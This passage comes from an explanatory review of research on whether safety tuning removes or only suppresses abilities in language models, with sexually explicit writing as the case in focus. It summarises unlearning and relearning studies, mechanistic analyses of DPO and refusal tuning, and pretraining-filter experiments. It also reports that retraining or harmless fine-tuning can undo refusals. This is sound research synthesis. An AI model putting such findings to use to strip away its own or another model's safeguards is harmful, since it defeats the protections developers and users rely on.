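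The results were different for facts learned later in training. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birthdays and then tried to erase them. After two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. Guessing on a four-choice question already gives 25 per cent, so little may have been left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which further training can easily reverse. If they are right, the ability to write explicit text would be harder to erase than the tendency to refuse, because a model normally learns the genre in pretraining and learns to refuse in fine-tuning.

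As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on the test birthdays was 31.2 per cent. Retraining on some birthdays therefore teaches almost nothing about the others, so a high score after unlearning must come from information still in the weights. They also checked that the test could detect facts they had hidden themselves. They stored the birthdays in a model's first layers, then used the later layers to hide them, which cut its accuracy from 98 to 35 per cent. Retraining raised accuracy to 83 per cent.

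Later studies have mostly agreed that unlearned material can come back. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers made a model forget the contents of news articles, then trained it on ordinary instructions and answers to repair its general abilities. The model also regained much of its ability to answer questions about the articles. The instructions probably contained none of the articles, so the model is unlikely to have relearned their contents. This is stronger evidence that the information survived than a quick return after training on the articles themselves. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a case where retraining recovered what a model had forgotten, although four other tests, including changes to the prompt, did not. A model may therefore still hold information that no prompt recovers.

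In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, retrained models improved but did not return to the original model's level. The gap was wider when the researchers had removed 30 to 50 per cent of the knowledge. Some of it may have been erased, or the retraining may have been too short. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery also depends on the retraining text. Sentences structured like the forgotten ones restored far more than sentences structured like the test questions. Two researchers could therefore retrain the same model for the same number of steps, but on different text, and reach opposite conclusions about what it had kept.

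*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) raises the more basic objection that retraining changes the weights and so produces a new model instead of examining the old one. This is a good reason not to use retraining to measure what users can get from a released assistant. The objection matters less for the savings test, because the comparison model goes through the same retraining, so any difference between the two models must come from what they had learned before.

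### The missing comparison for sexual text

Deeb and Roger's solution works for facts, but they point out that it does not cover skills such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others. Practice on some explicit passages likewise helps with writing others, so a quick return of the behaviour does not by itself show that the skill remained after safety training.

The right control is an otherwise identical model that never saw explicit text, like the model without twists in Jain and colleagues' study. No published study appears to have run this control for sexual text. Some models trained on filtered data have resisted retraining on other subjects, so the comparison is feasible in principle.

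The twist experiment is only a rough guide to the likely result. A large model's training data contains far more romance than a small model's children's stories contain near-twists, so a large model trained without explicit text might learn to write it sooner, and savings might be lower. But explicit scenes use vocabulary that is uncommon elsewhere, and a model with little exposure to it might take longer.

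The control model should also receive the same safety tuning. Retraining a safety-tuned model both ends its refusals and restores or teaches the ability to write explicit scenes. A control that had never learned to refuse would need only to learn the writing, so it would finish sooner and make the savings look smaller than they are. People would also have to judge whole scenes, because a model can learn explicit words well before it can write a coherent scene with them.

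Even savings of 90 per cent would be evidence only about the model's capability. Training on explicit stories makes any model more likely to write them, so how often a model writes them afterwards is not evidence of what it did by default before safety training.

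## What tuning changes inside the network

Researchers can look for a lost ability by retraining the model. They can also compare its weights and internal activity before and after tuning to check whether the parts that produced a behaviour are still there. The comparison studies discussed here measured toxicity, harmful requests or general preferences. None measured explicit writing, although two found parts of a network that promote sexual words.

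### How a network promotes a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token of the text, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. In GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 355 million weights, each vector has 1,024 numbers. Each of the model's 24 layers reads the vectors and adds to them in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model compares the last token's vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives that vocabulary token a higher probability of coming next.

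The output of a feed-forward step is a sum over many small units called neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are weights that stay fixed once training ends. The dot product $x\cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points in a similar direction to the "key vector" $k_i$. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. Its output scales the "value vector" $v_i$. The key vector therefore determines when a neuron acts, and the value vector determines which words it promotes. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer.

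A toy example with two numbers in the residual stream shows how a neuron can stop activating even though its own weights stay the same. Suppose the residual stream is $x = (10, 1)$, the neuron's key vector is $k = (0, 3)$, and its value vector promotes a sexual word. The dot product of $x$ and $k$ is 3, so the coefficient on the value vector is about 3. If each unit of the coefficient adds 1 to the word's score, the neuron makes the word about $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely relative to words it doesn't affect.

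Tuning now changes some earlier layers so that $x$ becomes $(10, -1)$. The dot product falls to −3 and the coefficient to about −0.004, so the neuron has almost no effect on the word. Its key and value vectors have not changed. The old and new versions of $x$ are also very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

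The neuron may still be active after some openings despite the same shift. If the first lines of an erotic story used to produce $x = (10, 5)$, the shift changes this to $(10, 3)$. The dot product is then 9, so the neuron still promotes the word strongly.

### Toxicity in GPT-2 medium

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something close to this toy case in a real model, GPT-2 medium. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to sort online comments into toxic and non-toxic using the model's final residual stream. They had 561,808 labelled comments, and the probe was 94 per cent accurate on the tenth they held back for testing. High accuracy is easier to reach if most comments are harmless, and, as Barez and colleagues point out, a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

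The researchers then looked for value vectors that pointed in a similar direction to the probe, and listed the words each one promoted most. Of the seven they print, six mainly promote swear words, insults or expressions of disgust, and one promotes words for sexual acts. They also reduced the 128 closest matches to a few underlying directions, and two of the top three promoted mostly sexual words. GPT-2 had learned these words even though OpenAI had filtered its training data.

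Lee and colleagues tested whether such vectors affect what the model writes by subtracting some of them from the residual stream during generation. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to between 0.245 and 0.305. They report this test for only three vectors (the probe's own, one for swear words and the first of the underlying directions). None of these was mainly sexual, so the study shows which sexual words a vector would promote, but not how much such a vector contributes to the model's writing.

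Next, they tuned the model with DPO on pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the other was text they had steered towards toxicity with the probe. They built 24,576 pairs, but training needed only about 6,000. On 1,199 openings from Gehman and colleagues' collection, chosen because they provoke extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model became only slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

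Tuning hardly changed the weights. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the toxic value vectors were essentially the same. The coefficients on those vectors dropped, however, because the residual stream shifted away from the matching keys. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset and trace it to tiny changes in many value vectors in earlier layers.

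Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, because most neurons are inactive at any given moment and GPT-2's version of $\sigma$ gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative coefficient. A change in an inactive neuron's value vector therefore enters the residual stream with its sign reversed.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypassed the capability to write toxic text rather than removing it. They could also restore the behaviour in the tuned model, which is stronger evidence than the similarity of the weights because it shows that the old parts still worked. They measured toxicity in general, so the result applies to explicit writing only by analogy.

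### Which neurons account for the effect

If DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons, quietening those neurons alone should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, using the same training pairs and the same 1,199 openings. In each untuned model, they used a technique called activation patching to set the coefficients of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

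They first patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe, then the much larger groups described below. The table shows the average toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

| Model | Untuned | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect from those 256 | Larger groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
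| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons explain about a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. With a narrower definition, which counted only neurons that clearly promote swear words, slurs or sexual content, the share was 19.7 per cent in GPT-2 and below 2 per cent in the other three. Yang and colleagues therefore call the earlier account incomplete. (The Mistral figure is a little uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives a score of 0.221 after DPO, which would make the share 18 per cent.)

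Most of the effect came from small changes across the whole network. A neuron adds to toxicity when its coefficient and value vector together push the residual stream in the toxic direction. Tuning can reduce that push by lowering the coefficient of a neuron whose value vector points towards toxicity, or by raising the coefficient of one whose value vector points away from it. Yang and colleagues split each kind by whether the coefficient was positive or negative before tuning, and the resulting four groups together contained 52 to 58 per cent of all neurons. The remaining neurons pushed slightly more towards toxicity after DPO than before.

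Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved 85 per cent of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94 per cent in Gemma. This result partly follows from how the groups were defined, since they include every neuron whose push towards toxicity had weakened and exclude those whose push had strengthened. The number of neurons is more informative. In Llama, the four groups contained about 239,000 neurons, with roughly a quarter in each.

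Yang and colleagues also reproduced DPO's effect without any training. They changed the coefficients of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, in the direction expected to reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, with some loss in a measure of text quality.

The two studies disagree about which neurons matter, but both conclude that the tuned model keeps its toxic capability. Yang and colleagues describe such capabilities as "merely thinly masked". Their evidence is less direct than Lee and colleagues', because they infer this from how small and scattered the changes were.

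One of Yang and colleagues' side results matters more for sexual content than their main findings. In GPT-2, they separated toxicity into three directions, roughly corresponding to strong swear words, mild insults and sexual terms. After DPO, 74 per cent of neurons contributed less to toxicity along at least one direction and more along another. A neuron could therefore push less towards swearing and more towards sexual words. They dropped this approach because it made the neurons impossible to group, and they give no total for the sexual direction, so the fall in overall toxicity could have come entirely from swearing and insults.

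### How tuning separates unsafe requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how models refuse requests, which is a different task from continuing an offensive sentence more politely. They used an artificial language, as Jain and Lubana had in the letter-counting experiments. Each input combined an operator (a task) with an operand (what to perform it on). In English, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are safe, so safety depends on the combination of operator and operand. Similarly, a model may explain a sexual act to a student but refuse to write a graphic scene about it.

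In the experiment, small transformers learned to apply rules (the operators) to strings from an artificial grammar (the operands). Each rule replaced every symbol in a string with another. The researchers then marked some combinations of rule and string as unsafe and trained the models to answer those with a single "null" symbol, which stood for a refusal. They compared supervised tuning, DPO and a form of unlearning as ways to train this refusal.

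After each of the three kinds of tuning, safe and unsafe inputs produced clearly separate clusters of internal activity. The clusters were further apart after stronger tuning. The unsafe cluster also became narrower, with a single direction accounting for about 62 per cent of its spread, compared with 12 per cent for safe inputs.

The weights show how the clusters form. Let $W$ be a matrix of feed-forward weights before safety tuning and $\Delta W$ the change that tuning makes. For an input $x$ to that matrix, the tuned model computes

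$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

For safe inputs, $\Delta W x$ was close to zero. For unsafe inputs, it was much larger and pointed mostly in directions that $W$ can't produce, so it couldn't cancel $Wx$. At this step, the model therefore still computes what it did before tuning, plus a new signal that later steps can use to produce a refusal. This fits suppression better than removal, although later steps could still discard the original result.

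The direction of the change has to be compared with a baseline. In GPT-2 medium, for example, the first feed-forward matrix turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, so before tuning it cannot produce outputs in at least three-quarters of the possible directions. In a network with those proportions, even a random change would point mostly in such directions. Jain and colleagues compared safety tuning with ordinary fine-tuning and found this tendency was stronger after safety tuning.

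They also added different multiples of the weight change $\Delta W$ to the original weights. Larger multiples separated safe and unsafe inputs more widely. For supervised tuning, multiples above one made the model refuse more reliably without hurting its performance on safe inputs.

Some unsafe inputs that differed from the tuning data produced activity much like that of safe inputs. The change in the weights barely affected how the model processed these unsafe inputs, and it carried out the unsafe task. The model had therefore kept the ability to perform the task, even after unlearning.

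Jain and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. The safe and unsafe instructions again formed separate clusters. But they compared Meta's base models with its chat models, which had also learned to follow instructions, so the differences can't be attributed to safety tuning alone, as they can in the artificial experiment.

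### Signs of deeper change

More recent studies have found larger changes by measuring the network's activity instead of its weights. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. On new examples, the residual stream in layer 22 of 26 changed very little by one measure, keeping a cosine similarity of 0.980 with its state before training.

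Chopra then described the same activity with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. Measured by features, the similarity at layer 22 was only 0.707. The toy case shows how both figures can be right. The residual stream in that case also kept a similarity of 0.98, but the one neuron that responded to it went from strongly active to almost inactive.

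Training unrelated to safety also lowered the similarity of features, to 0.708 for arithmetic problems and 0.557 for logical inference. The dictionary came from the model before the additional training, so it may describe the new activity poorly. Gemma had also already been instruction-tuned, so Chopra measured the effect of adding refusals to an assistant rather than the effect of turning a base model into one.

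The tuning method also affects how much changes. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods of preference training to three assistants with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used general preferences about good answers, with no focus on toxicity or sex. In each model, they measured how easily a probe could tell preferred answers from rejected ones:

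- Standard RLHF and one simpler variant, SimPO, left the internal patterns largely as they were.
- Two other methods, KTO and GRPO, made preferred and rejected answers easier to tell apart.
- DPO and a method called ORPO made them harder to tell apart in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. DPO rotated features that the original and tuned models shared, while ORPO weakened the relevant activity.

A change in a feature's direction is weak evidence that the model has lost or gained anything. Barez and colleagues warn that current methods can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that the model now represents in a different direction. When a feature seems to exist in only one of two models, they advise treating that as a hypothesis to test.

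The clearest damage in the study was to behaviour. After ORPO, Llama's average score on a general test of conversation fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, and its writing score fell from 6.70 to 1.70. Qwen's average fell from 7.35 to 5.41. Sinha and colleagues had trained only small additions to the attention weights, so the feed-forward value vectors, which promote words, were unchanged. A model can therefore keep all of these vectors and still write very badly. Scores fell in every category of the test, so the damage looks more like a failed training run than the removal of one skill, and retraining might have repaired it quickly.

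### What small changes in the weights can show

If safety tuning changes the weights only slightly, another small change can restore the original behaviour, which makes quick recovery plausible. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new with small weight changes, so testing whether an ability survived tuning still requires a comparison with a model that never had it.

Nor is a cosine similarity of 0.99 as close to identity as it sounds. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by

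$$\sqrt{2(1-0.99)} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 per cent of their length. The changes in Lee and colleagues' model were much smaller than this, with an average difference below 0.00001, but the similarity alone would not have shown that.

Very small changes can also have a large combined effect. To a first approximation, the change in a word's score is

$$\sum_j g_j\,\Delta\theta_j$$

where $\Delta\theta_j$ is the change in one weight and $g_j$ is how sensitive the score is to it. Suppose each of GPT-2 medium's 355 million weights moves by 0.00001, and each has a sensitivity of 0.001. If all the changes push the same way, the score moves by 3.55, and the word's odds change about 35-fold. If they push in random directions, they almost cancel out. Training pushes in a consistent direction, so an average distance can be tiny while the behaviour changes completely.

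The weights can also move a long way without changing any output, for example when the neurons in a layer are reordered along with their keys and value vectors. The distance between weights, whether small or large, is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's abilities have changed. Changing part of the network and observing the result is more reliable, though Barez and colleagues caution that such a change can affect several features at once. A successful test shows that a part influences the behaviour but does not fully explain how the model produces it.

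### From GPT-2 to current models

Some of the GPT-2 findings have held up in newer models. Yang and colleagues found that value vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in all four of their models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. None of the studies described here used a larger model, and outside researchers can't examine the internals of the most capable commercial models because their weights aren't public.

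The details have carried over less well. The toxic neurons that explained a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 explained about 3 per cent in Llama. Lee and colleagues' explanation of the offset also depends on inactive neurons with slightly negative coefficients. In GPT-2, 87 per cent of neurons had negative coefficients on average, but in the three newer models only about half did. Those models multiply each coefficient by a second factor that can itself be negative:

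$$m_i = \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,(x\cdot w_i)$$

A negative coefficient in Llama therefore does not necessarily mean that the neuron is nearly inactive, and tuning may shift the residual stream in some other way.

Both DPO studies also used much simpler training than developers use today. They started from base models and taught them a single preference about how to continue a text. A commercial assistant goes through several stages of training with many aims, and its developer may also have added refusals to the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes they found were so small and widely spread because their training penalised drift from the original model. A weaker penalty or longer training might change the model much more. Refusal directions in base models also suggest that part of the mechanism for refusing can exist before tuning.

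In Mistral 7B, one of the newer models, Yang and colleagues list a value vector whose top words concern sex, dating and pornography. It ranked 34th among the model's neurons for similarity to the toxicity probe, and they do not report how DPO affected it individually. Tuning against toxicity may also be a poor guide to tuning against erotica, because developers can treat the two differently, as GPT-5.5's results in Novelcrafter's test suggest.

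## Models trained without the material

The strongest test of what safety training does is to train one model on a corpus that includes a certain kind of material and another on the same corpus without it, then give both the same tuning and tests. Differences between the models before tuning come from exposure to the material, and changes afterwards come from tuning.

Tests of a released assistant alone can't show whether safety training removed sexually explicit behaviour or only suppressed it. An otherwise identical model that never saw explicit text would show how well a model can write it without exposure, and would provide the baseline for the savings test.

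The design is expensive because every comparison needs another model trained from scratch. The largest language models in the experiments below have 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. Removing text also changes the amount and variety of what remains, so a filtered model can differ from the unfiltered one for reasons unrelated to the missing material. None of these experiments removed sexual text alone.

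### Filtering for toxicity

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two corpora, C4 and the Pile (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). They used C4 without its usual obscene-word filter, scored each document's toxicity with Perspective API, and trained models on the documents that scored below various thresholds. They trained another model on the documents that passed the obscene-word filter. The models then completed prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection. The table shows the toxicity results for C4, on a scale from 0 to 100.

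| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | After toxic openings | After non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1 | 40.3 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3 | 34.8 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| Any listed obscene word | 78.6% | 74.7 | 31.8 |

The figures for unfiltered C4 are close to those Gehman and colleagues reported, so they are probably also the percentage of openings that led to at least one toxic text among many samples. That percentage is much higher than the share of samples that were toxic.

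The strictest filter removed two-fifths of the corpus. It halved the model's toxicity after non-toxic openings, but after toxic ones its toxicity score was still 55.0. Some toxic text will have got past the filter, and a toxic opening also shows the model what kind of text to write. Filtering therefore made the model much less likely to produce toxic text, but did not make it unable to.

The filters also removed a disproportionate amount of sexual text. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores scored 4.6 times the average on Perspective API's separate measure of sexual explicitness. But the results for the models' output group sexual content with insults and profanity, so they don't show how much filtering reduced sexual content alone.

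The study's closest test of filtering sexual material was a model trained on the Pile without its books. Books were the most profane, toxic and sexual of the Pile's sources, and made up about 7 per cent of the data. Leaving them out lowered toxicity from 45.4 to 43.5 after non-toxic openings, and from 88.9 to 87.4 after toxic ones. The changes are small, and the comparison is rough because the training data excluded every kind of book, from westerns to biographies, but kept any explicit material on the web pages.

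Longpre and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to recognise abusive language. On the hardest test set, the model trained on unfiltered C4 was right 84.2 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for the model trained on C4 with the strictest toxicity filter. Both had the same fine-tuning, so it did not fully make up for the filtering.

The smaller amount of training text doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a parallel experiment, a filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4, and the model trained on the remainder recognised abuse better than the one trained on the full dataset (86.6 per cent, up from 83.5). So the models probably learned something from abusive text that this much fine-tuning could not replace. These results concern recognising abusive text and may not apply to writing it.

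The quality filter also made the models' output about 10 per cent more toxic. It favoured text that resembled Wikipedia and books. Documents it rated high and low differed little in how sexually explicit they were, so a developer can't rely on this kind of filter to reduce explicit material.

### When exposure makes tuning work better

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that models trained on more toxic text ended up less toxic after tuning. If tuning merely hid what a model learned from its training text, the opposite should happen, because a model with less toxic training text would have less to hide. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five. They kept the amount of C4 text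 constant, so adding forum posts did not reduce the amount of ordinary text. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

They then tried to make the models less toxic with a prompt that asked for respectful text, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on general-purpose data, and with steering. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a "toxic" direction while it writes, without changing the weights. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose data included 10 per cent 4chan text. Toxicity is the Perspective API score, from 0 to 100, on 3,000 openings from Gehman and colleagues' collection. Loss is the average prediction error on ordinary web text, so higher is worse.

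| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

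The model trained on 4chan text was much more toxic than the model trained without it before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The difference was largest with DPO, which lowered toxicity by 33 points in the model trained on 4chan text and by 1.5 points in the other. The effect of tuning depended heavily on the training data, and testing either model alone would not have shown this.

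Adding more 4chan text reduced toxicity only up to a point. With DPO, toxicity was about as low at 15 per cent 4chan text (13.19) as at 10 per cent, but rose to 15.97 at 20 per cent.

Li and colleagues explain the results by how clearly a model represents toxicity internally. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features share directions. The researchers measure how far a feature overlaps with others by its entanglement:

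$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of feature $i$. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to every other feature. An entanglement of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another one, so a change to either changes both.

The researchers first tested this idea on a toy transformer that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions. Twelve directions can't all be at right angles in four dimensions, so the average entanglement can't fall below 0.43. Features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled. As the researchers added more examples of these features, their entanglement fell towards about 0.8, the level of the other features.

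If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model that has seen little of it will represent it along a direction that it also uses for unrelated things. Steering the model away from toxicity will then disturb those things as well. Training on more examples gives toxicity a more separate direction, so developers can suppress it more precisely.

The evidence from the Olmo models is modest. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step). When 25 per cent of the model's training data was 4chan text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average. More heads also had highly accurate probes, which matters more for steering because the steering used only the 30 best heads.

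The researchers also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about six toxic items for the C4 model and eleven for the model trained with 4chan text. "Sex" and "Gay" appear only in the C4 model's list. The C4 model may have separated sexual topics from abuse less well, but the lists are weak evidence because most of the items are odd word fragments.

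The explanation also fits the steering result better than the DPO result, because steering acts directly on such a direction and DPO does not. A simpler explanation for the DPO result is that 4chan posts have a distinctive style, so a model trained on many of them can become much less toxic just by no longer writing that way. The C4 model has no such style to drop, because any toxicity it has comes from pages that otherwise look like the rest of the web. Erotic stories are also a recognisable genre, so on either explanation, tuning might suppress explicit writing more easily in a model trained on a lot of it.

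Strong steering was costly. In the model with 4chan text, it raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23. The typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token therefore fell by a factor of

$$e^{3.23-2.62}\approx 1.8$$

compared with about 1.3 for the C4 model. The advantage of toxic training data also depends on how much damage a developer will accept. Medium steering of the model with 4chan text and strong steering of the C4 model raised the loss to similar levels (2.85 and 2.88), and their toxicity scores were also similar (14.28 and 13.33). On a second test, about hostility towards minority groups, the model with 4chan text kept a clear lead at that cost, 8.19 against 19.82. DPO gave a large reduction with almost no extra loss.

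These results concern abuse, since the posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The study also didn't retrain the models after DPO to see whether the toxicity would return. It does show that a low rate of some behaviour in a tuned model is poor evidence that its training text contained little of that behaviour, because the tuned model with the lower rate of toxicity had been trained on more toxic text.

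### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

Developers can also rewrite harmful pages or add examples of how to respond to them. *Safety Pretraining* compares these options in models with 1.7 billion parameters. A classifier gave each web page a harm score from 0 (safe) to 5. All the models later received the same kind of instruction tuning, which included refusals. They then received brief training on school mathematics problems, to test whether they would still refuse harmful requests after harmless training. The figures below are the percentages of harmful requests that each model complied with after the mathematics training.

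- With unfiltered pretraining data, the model complied with 38.8 per cent.
- With only pages that scored 0, it complied with 43.8 per cent.
- With safe pages plus rewritten versions of those that scored 1 to 3, the rate was 33.6 per cent. The rewriting turned harmful passages into explanations that put them in context.
- Adding dialogues in which a speaker refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1 per cent.
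- Adding educational articles about why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0 per cent.

The researchers reduced the rate further, to about 8 per cent, by inserting a warning tag into harmful pretraining passages and then, as the model generated text, discarding possible continuations that seemed likely to lead to the tag. When they did not introduce the tags until fine-tuning, the model still complied with about 30 per cent of requests.

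The paper concludes that "alignment is not unlearning" and that behaviours learned in pretraining remain in the model after later tuning. Its result for the filtered model fits this conclusion poorly. If the mathematics training had brought back behaviour learned from harmful pages, a model that had seen none of the flagged pages should have complied much less often than one that had seen them all. Instead it complied five points more often, a small difference that might be due to chance.

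A better explanation is that a language model learns to follow instructions from harmless examples and applies the habit to harmful requests unless something stops it. The researchers suggest that the filtered model could not learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. When harmless training weakens the refusals, the model may be returning to this general habit of following instructions, which no filter for harmful text would remove.

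It is less clear how much the mathematics training changed compliance. The paper describes compliance as near zero after instruction tuning, but also says that this training nearly quadrupled it in the standard model, which implies a starting rate of about 10 per cent.

Sexual or adult content was one of about eleven categories in the refusal dialogues, alongside fraud, hacking and physical harm. The test requests also mixed different kinds of harm, so none of the rates measures how the models handled requests for erotica. A high compliance rate is also little evidence of the quality of what a model wrote.

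### Filtering out facts

Filtering looks far more effective when the target is factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tested the models with questions about relatively harmless facts, as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A more selective version, used only in a later stage, ran the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. All the models trained on the same total of 550 billion tokens, which the filtered models reached by training on some of the remaining text more than once.

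The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the target questions, scoring at chance on one version of the test. Their scores on unrelated subjects were not noticeably lower. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training. According to the paper, safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

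The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a method that tries to scramble a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. It matched filtering on many ordinary tests, but quickly failed when they trained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores. One would expect this pattern if circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge and filtering had prevented the model from acquiring it.

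The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering can keep information out of a model's weights, but it can't stop a capable model from using information in its prompt.

These results generalise only to a limited extent. The tests covered knowledge, mostly through multiple-choice questions, and a more effective form of retraining might have succeeded sooner. O'Brien and colleagues also note that anyone able to run a few hundred steps of retraining can probably run several thousand. They think good training text would be harder to obtain, and report that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Erotica is plentiful, so someone who wanted to retrain a model on it would not face that obstacle.

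To reconcile their results with the other two studies, O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. They suspect it works poorly for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. They also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtered versions were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones.

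The conjecture fits the evidence, but the studies differ in more than their subjects. Deep Ignorance used models at least four times as large as those in the other studies, trained them on many times as much text as Li and colleagues used, and measured correct answers instead of toxicity or compliance. A direct test would filter a body of facts out of one copy of a corpus and a propensity out of another, train a model on each, and then retrain both models in the same way.

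### Is explicit writing knowledge or a propensity?

Explicit writing resembles precise knowledge in some respects. It is concentrated in a small share of documents, about 1 to 2 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, and it has vocabulary and conventions that are uncommon elsewhere. A model that hasn't learned them might respond to a request for a graphic scene with euphemisms or a medical description, even when it doesn't refuse. A model needs much less to produce toxic text, since one common insult is enough.

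A model can write a sexually explicit scene without knowing any particular fact, because it can use another word in place of one it doesn't know. It has no equally good substitute for the answer to a biology question. When explicit material is removed from the training data, the rest still teaches much of what a scene needs, including some of the special vocabulary, which appears in medical pages, dictionaries, book reviews and mainstream novels.

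Training on related text can improve a filtered model's performance even on factual subjects. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology documents that they had deliberately filled with errors, and the models often scored higher on the real questions. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the tests. Romance novels would be much better preparation for explicit writing, because nothing in them has to be factually correct.

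Practice also carries over from one explicit scene to another in a way that it does not for unrelated facts, so the two should respond differently to retraining. Imagine that an ability consists of $K$ separate items, that each new document teaches a random $m$ of them, and that the model remembers everything it reads. After $n$ documents, the average share of the items that it has learned is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{K}\right)^n$$

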